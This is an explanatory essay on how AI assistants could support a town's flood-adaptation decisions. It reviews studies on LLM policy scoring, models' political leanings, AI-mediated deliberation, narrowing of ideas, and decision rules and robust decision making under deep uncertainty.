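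For comparison, members of the researchers' own lab, mostly students with a few faculty, had scored 21 policies on the nine quality-of-life criteria. Eleven policies appeared in both exercises, and the same four ranked highest in both: complete streets, safe streets, cleaner personal transport and nature-based measures such as wetlands. Bina and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was in "rough agreement" with the people and could provide a starting point for discussion.

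Nearly all the agreement between the two rankings of the 11 policies is at the top. The rankings correlate at about 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among the seven policies below the top four, the correlation is zero, and it stays at zero if only GPT-4's quality-of-life scores count. For example, the lab's members ranked food rescue programmes fifth, while GPT-4's scores put them tenth. A town could have used either list to find a few popular ideas, but the lists differ considerably on which policies to cut.

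Even close agreement would not have shown that the scores were right, because neither group measured what the policies do. Some of GPT-4's scores also seem inconsistent with its explanations. For example, it described a ban on petrol leaf blowers as mainly a way to cut emissions, with only an indirect link to adaptation. But it gave the ban 6 out of 10 for adaptation and 4 to 5 for mitigation.

The comparison also can't be used to judge the weights, since no resident chose them. Equal weights gave quality of life nine elevenths of the total only because the researchers had listed nine criteria for it. When they counted only mitigation and adaptation, complete streets fell from first to joint fourth, nature-based measures rose to first, and electric vehicles for the town's own fleet rose from seventh to second. To their credit, they published these alternative rankings side by side and presented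 the table as a draft for the public to revise.

Later systems can probably fill in such tables more consistently. Even older systems could learn to reproduce scores that experts have already agreed on. In *One for All*, Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025) tested language models on three such tasks. The models matched the reference answers about 60% of the time at first and about 95% after further training on the task. The town can't train a model this way because it has no reference answers.

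### Models' political leanings

If the mayor asks the assistant to suggest weights, any political leanings the language model has could affect its suggestions. Studies using political questionnaires have mostly placed language models left of centre. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports the same from 20 role-played scenarios. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly to the right, but by too little to rule out chance. The scores were stable, moving by less than 8.5 points over the four stages of a scenario.

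A model that answers one kind of question consistently may answer another kind differently. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested this using political questions from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. The first part used a questionnaire of 75 policy questions that 184 members of parliament had also answered. All 66 models were in a narrow area left of the average member, and they generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens. The second part presented leading models with 48 real referenda from 2021 to 2026, using the official summaries that voters receive.

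On the referenda, the eight models that gave usable answers mostly sided with the centre. Their agreement with the Centre party was 22 percentage points higher than their agreement with the Social Democrats, whereas on the questionnaire it had been 4 points lower. How far left a model stood on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referenda.

This may be partly because left-wing parties recommend change more often. A model that is more likely to reject change when given a specific proposal would then look more conservative, even if it rejected proposals from both sides equally. Two models did reject progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referenda and Mistral Large on 40. If the town's assistant had the same tendency, it might lean towards STAGED because that option delays the biggest change, and the mayor could easily mistake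 this for prudence.

The language of the question also mattered for some models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the referenda, but Mistral Large did so on only half. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five ways of changing the prompt on 24 political issues and found that changing the language shifted the models' positions most. It also found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government where the other models mostly opposed it. Barmettler found that a model's country of origin had no effect on its answers to the Swiss questionnaire, perhaps because few Swiss policy questions involve the Chinese government's interests.

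These results come from forced choices. Barmettler asked for a one-word vote, whereas an assistant advising a mayor would normally explain itself and describe the other side. The models may also have read about how some of the referenda turned out. And they were voting on Swiss bills, while nobody seems to have studied how much weight they give to flood safety. Still, the mayor can run a simple check by asking for weights several times, with the question worded differently or in another language. If the numbers move a lot, they don't reflect a settled judgement about the town.

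Asking several models is a weaker check than it seems. On the Swiss questionnaire, leading models from different families agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did. If five assistants suggest similar weights, their answers may therefore be closer to one opinion than to five independent ones.

### What "better" means

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, the computer scientist Rehak (2025) objects in principle to using AI to find better policies. A system needs a definition of success before it can optimise anything. This is easy to supply for some tasks, such as the uncontroversial one of predicting from a machine's vibrations when a part will fail. It is already harder to supply for helping pupils learn, because people who share that goal may still object to tracking children's behaviour or to changing the teacher's role.

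People disagree about what "better political decisions" are. They would have to agree on what "better" means before a system could optimise for it, and reaching that agreement is most of the political work. Rehak therefore calls it circular to expect AI to supply an apolitical answer. If a program calculated that a city should ban cars, residents would ask who had decided how to weigh cyclists' safety against parking, and they would resume the same disagreement.

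Pérez-Ortiz makes a related point about social media companies, which measure success by clicks and time spent and so treat whatever people react to as what they want. An audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm found that it promoted angry political posts that users did not prefer. When values are in dispute, Pérez-Ortiz recommends a Pareto-style evaluation, which drops an option only if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids having to weight the criteria, but it often leaves several options to choose between. It would eliminate none of the town's options, since WALL is best on safety, STAGED on cost and BUYOUT on habitat.

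Rehak's argument seems sound, and the town's weight table is a small example of it. The argument rules out using AI to replace debate about values, but AI might still help people have that debate.

People have agreed on how much each factor should count even in very painful choices. In the early 2000s, the United States allocated donated kidneys by time on the waiting list and the extra years of life a patient could expect. Patients and doctors asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored urgency. After many rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who describe this case in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, note that the process took 20 years and hope AI could make such consultation faster.

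### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt to help groups in this way is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how free discussion can lead to agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built it at Google DeepMind and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. A group of about five considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and the members never talk to each other directly:

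1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes in an election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those.

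To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offered a bonus for statements the group liked. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%. This is a modest advantage over mediators who were trained for the task but were not professionals.

The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, so an evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous one scores 100. The score rose by about 8 points on average after the sessions. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. When members of other groups only read each other's opinions, without mediation, their agreement did not change.

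The researchers also checked whether the machine gave minority opinions too little weight. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the round of criticism. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The last test was an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

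These results answer part of the critique. People who disagreed took about 15 minutes per question to find wording that most of them could accept. But the statements did not commit them to anything. A group can endorse a paragraph about protecting both families and public money without saying how many dollars it would spend to keep a street, and the town needs that figure to set its weights. The machine also could not check facts, so a group that believed the sea was falling could have agreed on a well-written statement saying so.

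### Objections to aiming for agreement

The Habermas Machine measures success by how strongly the group endorses the statement it writes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should be organised to produce consensus. On this view, a group can deliberate well and still disagree, and a system that rewards endorsement may push people to give up a disagreement they should have kept. The machine's designers anticipated this objection and argued that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

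Choosing a rule for combining preferences is also a value choice, much like choosing the town's weights. An earlier version of the system could maximise either average approval or the approval of the least satisfied member. Suppose seven of ten residents would rate one statement 9 and the other three would rate it 2, while all ten would rate a second statement 6. The first rule would select the first statement, which averages 6.9, while the second rule would select the second statement, because its lowest rating is 6 rather than 2.

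Ordinary language models seem to represent minority views less well than the Habermas Machine did. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 18 models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views and varied with the order in which the models read the opinions. The Habermas Machine worked with far smaller groups and chose among drafts by an election in which every member had a vote. A mayor who asks a chatbot to summarise 500 residents' letters has neither of these safeguards.

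For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest a method they haven't yet tested, in which 1,000 residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among tables, then among clusters of tables, and residents could inspect the statements at each stage. A small group scattered across the town, such as wheelchair users, might have one member at each of a few tables, and its views might be left out of the statements before the second stage. The researchers also warn that aiming for endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements.

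*Habermolt* (2026) points to a different limit: people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. That saves time, but a representative can only argue for views its owner already has. If a resident has never decided how much the neighbourhood is worth in taxes, the representative will have to invent an answer.

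Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, used AI earlier in the process and left the discussion to people. In their study, 1,173 Americans met online in groups of three to discuss one of three disputed policies, such as police use of live facial recognition. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

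The chatbot groups scored higher on a standard index of discussion quality, which covers giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Their average score was 0.31 standard deviations above that of the video groups, so a typical chatbot group did better than roughly 62% of them. It was 0.27 standard deviations above that of the groups that had reflected in writing. The benefit was greatest where members disagreed.

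The language model behind the chatbot also scored the discussions. The researchers checked its scores against another model and against human readings of 108 messages, which makes a serious distortion less likely. A greater concern is that people who used the chatbot tended to change their opinions during that private conversation, whereas the others tended to do so during the group discussion. The chatbot had instructions to stay neutral, but a biased one could influence residents before they heard from any neighbours.

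*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports such tools but recommends that designers judge them by the quality of the discussion, not by user satisfaction. The town could reasonably have residents reflect with a chatbot and then argue about the weights in person. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better weights, and it isn't clear what a test would measure.

### Showing, varying and attributing the weights

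The assistant can avoid deciding for the council by separating scores from weights. Engineers and accountants can defend or correct the scores for safety and cost. The council members should choose the weights, and each could write down their own before seeing the totals, so that nobody adjusts them to reach a favourite answer. If every member's weights lead to the same option, the council does not need to agree on the weights.

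If they don't, the assistant can work out the weights at which the winning option changes. With habitat fixed at 0.1, STAGED leads until safety's weight reaches about 0.54, WALL leads above that, and BUYOUT never wins. So a council that cares little about the marsh needs to debate only how to weigh safety against cost. Across all possible sets of weights, BUYOUT wins in about 51%, STAGED in 37% and WALL in 12%. Most residents may hold weights in the 12% where WALL wins, so these percentages don't measure public support.

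Varying the scores is just as useful. With the weights in the first row of the table, WALL scores 6.5 and BUYOUT scores 6.3. If a second engineer rates the wall's safety at 8 instead of 9, WALL drops to 5.9, below BUYOUT. The council might then learn more from surveying the seabed again than from further debate about values.

Trying different weights can also help a mayor who is unsure of their own values. Seeing that even a small weight on the marsh changes the result may prompt the mayor to decide how much the marsh matters. The assistant should then offer several sets of weights rather than one recommended set with a reset button, because many people keep the default.

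The report should also list who supplied each number. It might list the safety scores as the engineer's estimates, the weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 as a councillor's proposal from Tuesday, and the 2% discount rate as the assistant's assumption, with a note that the higher wall's benefits cover its cost at 2% but not at 5%.

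## Finding options and comparing them when the future is uncertain

Weights can only rank the options already in the table. The town's council also needs evidence about each option, some assurance that nobody has missed a better one, and a way to compare costs that depend on how far the sea rises. Governments choosing climate policies have the same needs on a larger scale, and researchers have built AI tools to help.

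In *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 8,500 publications on AI in sustainability research, with partial funding from Google DeepMind. One chapter, the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure*, describes tools that summarise national climate pledges, simulate how people cooperate, or gather studies for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. In a Dutch project, stakeholders compare AI-generated flood plans that balance the needs of farms, cities and shipping. Some chatbots answer questions from assessment reports. ChatClimate, built in 2023, looks up passages in IPCC reports before GPT-4 writes an answer, so users can check the source.

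### Sorting documents and summarising the science

In *Large language models in climate and sustainability policy*, Larosa, Hoyas and colleagues (2025) used language models to read the pledges that countries submit under the Paris Agreement. The models had to match each paragraph to the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as ending hunger, and classify it as describing an opportunity or a risk for climate action.

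GPT-3.5's answers varied depending on whether the researchers asked for the most "dominant", "relevant" or "prominent" goals in a text. They chose Gemini 1.0 because they judged it more consistent, and needed eight attempts to write the final prompt. No answer key existed for the pledges, so they checked the results by hand.

A second study covered research papers, national reports, news and civil society projects. The researchers compared the model's labels with a database that experts had compiled for the European Commission, and about 80% of the goals matched. The model identified the partnerships goal too rarely and the poverty goal too often. A policy maker would probably care more about whether the model could tell when progress on one goal would help or harm another, which the 80% figure doesn't measure.

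Larosa and colleagues also point out that policy texts result from bargaining and may conceal what their writers intended. A country might leave coal out of its pledge because its ministers couldn't agree on it. A program that counts topics would show that the pledge doesn't mention coal, but not why.

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used an assistant built on Gemini for a harder task. They assessed the stability of the Atlantic currents that carry heat north, a subject on which the evidence conflicts. The assistant drafted an outline and then each section, and the scientists revised the text through 104 versions. This took them about 46.5 hours in total, and they thought it would normally take 100 to 200.

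The scientists kept most of the assistant's text, but added enough of their own to make up 58.3% of the final content. In the section on whether the currents are already slowing, the assistant's draft cited 7 papers and the scientists' version cited 31. The assistant also had trouble combining numerical results, overlooked caveats, mixed up reference numbers and sometimes backed down when a scientist disagreed.

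The time saving is plausible but not well established. The scientists co-wrote the paper and estimated the normal time themselves, and no comparison group did the job without AI. The log also left out work done outside the tool, such as offline proofreading. For the town, the results suggest that an engineer who knows the local tide records should check the assistant's draft for missing evidence as well as mistakes.

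### Simulated policy makers

Zeng, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models*, had GPT-4 act as a government in a simulation of land use in Europe. It had to keep meat production at its starting level by changing a tax while demand rose for 70 years. At each policy review, GPT-4 received a record of its earlier tax changes and of how far production had been from the target. It then chose a tax change between −5 and +5.

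With no policy, production reached about 140% above the target. A search program that could try out many sequences of taxes kept production close to the target, but its tax changes swung wildly from year to year. The GPT-4 versions fell between these extremes:

- A version that explained its reasoning before choosing let production climb to between 100% and 120% above the target, then brought it back once demand stopped rising.
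- A version that chose first and explained afterwards never reached the target. Once it described a tax cut as reasonable but submitted an increase.
- A version that also received a summary of its earlier decisions made small, steady changes and reached the target more smoothly.
- A version that wrote a discussion among five characters, including a meat producer and an environmentalist, never changed the tax by more than two levels and missed the target.

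The search program is a demanding standard because it could run through the whole simulation in advance and GPT-4 could not. Some differences between versions may also be due to chance, since GPT-4's cost and access limits made it difficult to do many repeat runs.

A human operator had to read GPT-4's proposals throughout the development of the prompts, reject those that were based on a misunderstanding of the task or used the wrong format, and explain what to change. GPT-4 also kept confusing the goal of holding production steady with that of matching demand, so the researchers removed the demand figures from its instructions. This prevented the confusion, but it also meant GPT-4 could not see why production was rising. At one point GPT-4 attributed the surplus to its own tax increases and then raised the tax again.

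Zeng and colleagues count GPT-4's caution as a strength, because real governments also tend to move in small steps and wait for results. That makes sense in a simulation of governments, but the same caution could be a fault in an adviser if the problem calls for a large change.

### Do chatbots favour small steps?

Hamish van der Ven and colleagues looked for this kind of caution in chatbots' answers about the environment. According to Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025), they wrote 14 prompts about the evidence, causes, consequences and solutions of environmental problems. Three researchers each put all the prompts to four chatbots for nine problems, including climate change, deforestation and fisheries decline, which produced 1,512 answers. The researchers coded the answers for several kinds of bias and counted how often certain words appeared.

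The chatbots mostly proposed incremental solutions, and van der Ven was surprised at how often they recommended public awareness and education. They held governments responsible far more often than businesses or investors. Newer chatbots were as biased as older ones. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, van der Ven adds that the term "environmental justice" hardly ever appeared and that the chatbots avoided proposals such as rethinking endless economic growth.

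Those chatbots (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude Instant and Claude 2) are now several generations old, and the published accounts don't compare them with human advisers, who might be just as cautious. The label "incremental" also involves a political judgement, since some economists would think it sensible to leave out proposals to end growth. But an omission matters more when a user is drawing up a list of options than when they are choosing from one, because the mayor can't consider a radical option that isn't on the list.

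*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) raises a similar concern that models that appear green may not recommend far-reaching strategies. One explanation it gives is that models learn from past text and so are less likely to suggest solutions missing from it. This can't be the full explanation, because people have been publishing radical environmental proposals for decades. Training models to give answers that people rate highly may also contribute, if raters prefer uncontroversial advice.

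Public attention to an issue may also affect a model's answers. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide the welfare budgets of Spain and Germany, and all four departed from the real budgets in a similar way. The paper attributes this to training text that discusses housing and youth unemployment far more than pensions and routine health spending. A town's assistant might suggest building a sea wall more readily than clearing a blocked drain, and asking another company's model might not correct this.

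### Whether AI narrows the variety of ideas

In one experiment on creative work, only 6% of the ideas for a toy that people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the ideas people produced without it. This was the most extreme result reported by *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research. The AI-assisted ideas had nevertheless received higher ratings for creativity.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in ideas for products for college students that would sell for under $50. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as people's to be in the top 10%, measured by whether customers said they would buy the product, but they were also more alike. When the researchers reanalysed data from other creativity studies, the AI-generated ideas were less varied in every study, though the gap ranged from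 small to very large.

A company looking for one good product may not mind that the ideas are similar, because it needs only the best one and can ask customers what they would buy. The town also needs only one plan, but it has no comparable test. Because it can't easily tell which of fifty similar plans is best, it needs options that would fail for different reasons.

Terwiesch and colleagues also found ways to recover much of the variety. Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones. Variety also increased when the researchers combined ideas from several companies' models, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or gave the model different characters or design limits. Having people name the needs and AI suggest the solutions worked particularly well. When asked for 1,000 ideas instead of 100, AI produced nearly as wide a range of ideas as people did, although it still rarely reached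 some kinds of idea that people had thought of.

The timing of AI's help matters as well. In a preregistered experiment, Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and some thought of a metaphor themselves and had AI help only with explaining it. The researchers measured how close each metaphor was in meaning to the average of the others on the same topic. A lower score in this table means more variety:

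| How people worked | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Own idea, AI helps explain it | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Variety fell clearly only when AI supplied the ideas. In that case, the non-native speakers' extra variety also became too small for the researchers to detect. Dong and Yakura also had three models imitate every participant from details such as age, education and first language. When the models wrote first in the participants' own languages, the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.528, worse than any of the human groups. Making the models' word choices more random improved the scores to about 0.50, which was still worse than every human group. Only one model at one setting did better, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish. The town therefore shouldn't use fifty simulated residents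 in place of a meeting with real ones.

Ideas from AI generally raised the ratings of individual writers' metaphors, so each writer had a reason to use AI even though it made the group's metaphors less varied. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026), a large study of story writing and scientific hypotheses, found that variety declined as more people used AI, although the quality of individual work improved. If fifty coastal towns ask the same assistant, each may get a better plan than it would have written alone, but the towns will have fewer different plans to learn from.

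Another experiment had more favourable results for people and AI working together. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026), groups guessed a hidden word over ten rounds. After each guess, the player saw a score for how close it was in meaning to the hidden word, and each new player saw the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people with Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average best score of 87.8, compared with 65.3 for AI-only groups. Human-only groups started more slowly but caught up by the last rounds.

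People in the mixed groups offered more unique words than people in all-human groups, which goes against the idea that AI always makes people's contributions more alike. Across the mixed groups as a whole, 58% of guesses were unique, compared with 86% for people working alone. But people working alone did worse at finding the word, so more variety did not by itself mean a better search. However, players learned after every guess whether they were getting closer, and a council comparing flood plans gets no such feedback.

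None of these experiments involved public policy, so they support only modest advice. Residents and engineers could write down their ideas before seeing the assistant's. The mayor could then ask for options under different limits, such as no construction or a cost under $20 million, and give the same request to more than one model. One of those lists might well include raising the houses on piers.

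### Three ways to choose under deep uncertainty

Once the council has its options, it must compare them under deep uncertainty. Engineers use different models of how floods spread, nobody can give a firm probability of a high sea level, and residents disagree about what a neighbourhood is worth.

Good laboratory results may be weak evidence of how well a model would handle such a decision. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five models on tasks involving uncertainty, risk and rule changes. Those tasks are well defined, so researchers can work out what a near-optimal choice is. But the town makes its choice once and can't find out what the other options would have cost.

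Suppose the town's engineers estimate the total cost of each option over fifty years, in millions of dollars, including flood damage and with later costs already discounted. A single score for cost, as in weighted scoring, would hide how much these figures depend on the sea. The table gives each option's regret in brackets, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest option for that future:

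| Option | Low rise | Middle rise | High rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALL | 100 (50) | 110 (5) | 150 (25) |
| BUYOUT | 120 (70) | 120 (15) | 125 (0) |
| STAGED | 50 (0) | 105 (0) | 230 (105) |

If the council accepts probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the three futures, it can choose the lowest expected cost. For STAGED this is 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 105 + 0.2 × 230 = 102.5. If it doesn't trust the probabilities, it can choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, or the one whose worst case costs least. Each rule selects a different option:

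| Rule | WALL | BUYOUT | STAGED | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 113 | 121 | 102.5 | STAGED |
| Smallest maximum regret | 50 | 70 | 105 | WALL |
| Lowest worst-case cost | 150 | 125 | 230 | BUYOUT |

All three choices follow correctly from the same costs, so an assistant that reports only one has also chosen which rule to use. Each rule has a weakness. Expected cost relies on probabilities that may be little better than guesses. The worst-case rule depends only on each option's most expensive outcome, so the result would still be BUYOUT even if STAGED cost nothing when the sea rose slowly.

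An option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. If the council drops STAGED, WALL becomes the cheapest option in the low and middle futures. WALL's largest regret is then 25 and BUYOUT's is 20, so the rule switches from WALL to BUYOUT even though neither option's costs have changed. The assistant can therefore change the result by omitting an option, even one the council would not have chosen.

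The council may not need exact probabilities to use expected cost. If the probabilities of the low and middle futures stay in a ratio of five to three, STAGED is cheapest on average when the chance of a high rise is below about 29%. WALL is cheapest between 29% and 39%, and BUYOUT above that. Experts who can't agree on an exact chance may still agree that it is below a quarter, which would be enough to choose STAGED on cost.

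### Robust decision making

Three futures are too few for a serious analysis, and the rise of the sea is only one of the things the town doesn't know. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for problems like this. It looks for a plan that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists among its strengths that it doesn't need probabilities at the start. It works roughly like this:

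1. The analysts and the people affected list the goals, the options, the uncertain factors and how these are connected.
2. A computer model combines different values of the uncertain factors into hundreds or thousands of futures.
3. The analysts run every option through every future and record where it fails to meet the goals.
4. They look for a simple description of the futures in which an option fails.
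5. They change the option to deal with those futures, or add a new one, and run the test again.

Suppose the town can't spend more than $140 million. In the table of costs, WALL and STAGED exceed this limit when the sea rises fast, while BUYOUT never does. But BUYOUT looks safe partly because the table varies only how fast the sea rises, not house prices. If $100 million of BUYOUT's cost is for buying homes and prices turn out 25% higher, it exceeds the limit in every future, costing at least $145 million. Similarly, if $80 million of WALL's cost is construction and the builder overruns by 40%, WALL costs $142 million even with a middle rise.

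Three possible values each for sea level, house prices, building costs and the town's tax revenue give 81 futures, so testing three options takes 243 runs. A person can't easily see a pattern in so many results, so analysts use a program for the fourth step. If STAGED fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, the program might find that 150 of those failures are among the 180 futures in which the sea rises by more than 8 millimetres a year and building takes more than ten years. Those two conditions cover 75% of the failures, and STAGED fails in 83% of the futures that meet them. The council can discuss two conditions much more easily than a list of 200 cases.

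The council still has to judge whether such a future is likely enough to worry about, but it does so at the end, when it knows what it needs the probability for. It also shouldn't read "fails in 200 of 1,000 futures" as a 20% risk, because the analysts chose the range for each factor, and a wider range for sea level would have produced more failures.

The method can also use several models when experts don't agree on one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applied it to integrated assessment models of the climate and economy without assigning each model a probability. It found that policies chosen to hold up across the models cut emissions faster. Using several models doesn't protect against a mistake they all share or an event none of them includes, such as jellyfish clogging a power plant's cooling intakes.

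### Plans with signposts

The fifth step often leads to a plan that changes over time. STAGED partly does this by leaving the decision about the wall until 2040, but that date stays the same however fast the sea rises. Planners can improve the plan by adding a signpost (something the town measures regularly) and a trigger (the value at which the town must act).

Suppose the old wall can withstand another 20 centimetres of sea-level rise, and the town needs ten years to vote on, design and build a new one. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year from 2026, the old wall reaches its limit in 2046. If the council starts the process in 2040, the new wall will be finished in 2050, four years too late. If it instead starts when the sea has risen 10 centimetres, it will start in 2036 and finish just in time. If the sea rises by only a quarter of a centimetre a year, the same rule means the council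 won't start until 2066, so the town can put off paying for a new wall for another 30 years.

Winds and currents can shift the yearly average sea level by several centimetres, so the town should use an average over several years and set the trigger lower to allow for the delay this adds.

Preparing to act quickly costs money. Suppose buying the land and designing the wall now brings the cost of STAGED with a trigger to 65, 115 and 160 in the three futures. Its expected cost is then 99 and its largest regret is 35, so it beats all the original options on both measures, though BUYOUT still has the lowest worst-case cost.

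These figures assume the council acts when the trigger is reached. If it ignores or misses the trigger when the sea is rising fast, the total cost might be 240. If the chance of that exceeds about 22%, the plan costs more on average than ordinary STAGED. A later council may well be tempted to wait, because the wall will be expensive and the streets may be dry that year. The town can reduce the risk by passing the rule and setting aside some of the money in advance.

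London has used a plan of this kind since 2012. The Environment Agency monitors sea level, the condition of flood defences and other indicators, and its strategy for the Thames Estuary sets out what to do if they change faster than expected. After a review in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050.

Signposts partly make up for the lack of a stopping rule in wicked problems. The council can't know when it has solved the flood problem, but it can agree to stop arguing until a signpost reaches its trigger. Signposts can track what residents want as well as physical conditions. For example, the town could reopen the question of whether people still want to stay on the lowest streets once a certain number of households ask to sell.

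But a plan can change later only if its early steps keep other options open. Roads and flood warnings are useful whatever the town does later, but a street that the town has bought and flooded to make a marsh is gone for good. The choice of trigger also depends partly on values, because a lower trigger makes the families behind the wall safer but commits taxpayers to paying sooner.

### Tests of AI on this kind of analysis

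There seems to be no published test in which a language model carries out a whole robust decision analysis. Pei and colleagues come closest with their AI-built planning models. They wrote their prompts so that the resulting programs could run in the EMA Workbench, software that tests plans across many futures, but they evaluated only the first step and did not compare policies. They also consider language models better suited to supporting decisions than to planning on their own, because the models don't reason reliably enough over many steps.

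Researchers have also tested reinforcement learning, a different kind of AI in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, on plans that change over time. *GNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Coastal Emergency Response under Extreme Water Levels* (2026) cites a study in which Kairui Feng and colleagues simulated sea walls for Manhattan. They found that a program that kept adjusting its plan to the observed sea level had lower expected costs than conventional methods, which supports the case for signposts. But the program had a definite score to improve, the expected cost, and someone had already chosen the options and the simulated futures.

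A language model agent could already do much of the routine work, such as writing the code, simulating thousands of futures and checking the tide gauge every month. Researchers can check the calculations, and they could test the agent's search for failures by giving it a planning model with a known weakness to find.

Testing whether the agent had included the right futures would be harder. If AI narrows the range of futures people consider, as it can narrow the range of their ideas, a plan could pass thousands of tests that all leave out the same danger. Before the assistant suggests its own list of ways each plan might fail, the town could ask the fire service, an insurer and families on the lowest streets for theirs. One of them may remember the winter when the only road out flooded before the warning came.

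## Advising the person who decides

After the tests and meetings, the mayor still has to recommend something to the council. The assistant could name one option, set out several with their trade-offs, or raise questions and objections about the mayor's own plan. If the town allowed it, the assistant could make the decision itself.

A single recommendation takes the least of the mayor's time. It makes the most sense when the assistant has a record of being right more often than the person it advises, but no such record can exist for a question like whether to move the lowest streets. A recommendation like "Build the wall" also doesn't show the weights and the decision rule behind it.

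Offering several options leaves those choices with the council. The mayor can see that STAGED is cheapest unless the sea rises fast, and can argue about how likely that is. This takes more work, and the assistant still influences the result by choosing which options to list. A mayor with forty pages of trade-offs and a meeting in an hour may ask for a recommendation anyway.

Questions and objections are useful partly because the mayor can often judge them without knowing the best answer to the whole problem. For example, the assistant can ask who will pay for the pumps behind the wall without knowing which option is best, and the mayor can find out whether anyone has budgeted for them. But the mayor needs time to think about objections, and could miss an important one among ten trivial ones.

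Letting the AI decide makes sense for small, frequent decisions where speed matters and mistakes are soon noticed, such as when to run the drainage pumps. But if the AI chose between WALL, BUYOUT and STAGED, residents who disagreed with the choice would have nobody to vote out.

Nobody seems to have compared all four kinds of help on the same problem. Most experiments test one or two, usually on tasks that researchers can score.

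### An assistant that only asks questions

*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) tested the questioning approach on a problem much like the town's. In the study, 270 secondary-school pupils, with an average age of 14.6, considered how a community should respond to worsening climate impacts. Ninety investigated the problem with an AI assistant that asked questions, pressed for evidence and brought up people they had overlooked, but would not make the decision. Another ninety did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help. The remaining ninety covered the material in ordinary lessons.

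Before and after the lessons, each pupil filled in a worksheet with seven steps, from defining the problem to monitoring the results. Coders scored each step from 1 to 4, so the total could range from 7 to 28.

| Group | Before | After | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 5.99 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.63 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.59 |

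The AI group gained 3.4 points more than the pupils in ordinary lessons. Investigation without AI accounts for about 2.0 of those points, and the AI added about 1.4, equivalent to moving up a level on one or two of the seven steps. The AI helped most with planning how to carry out a decision, monitoring the results and considering the people affected. It added little to defining the problem or comparing options against criteria, the steps the town's council argues about most.

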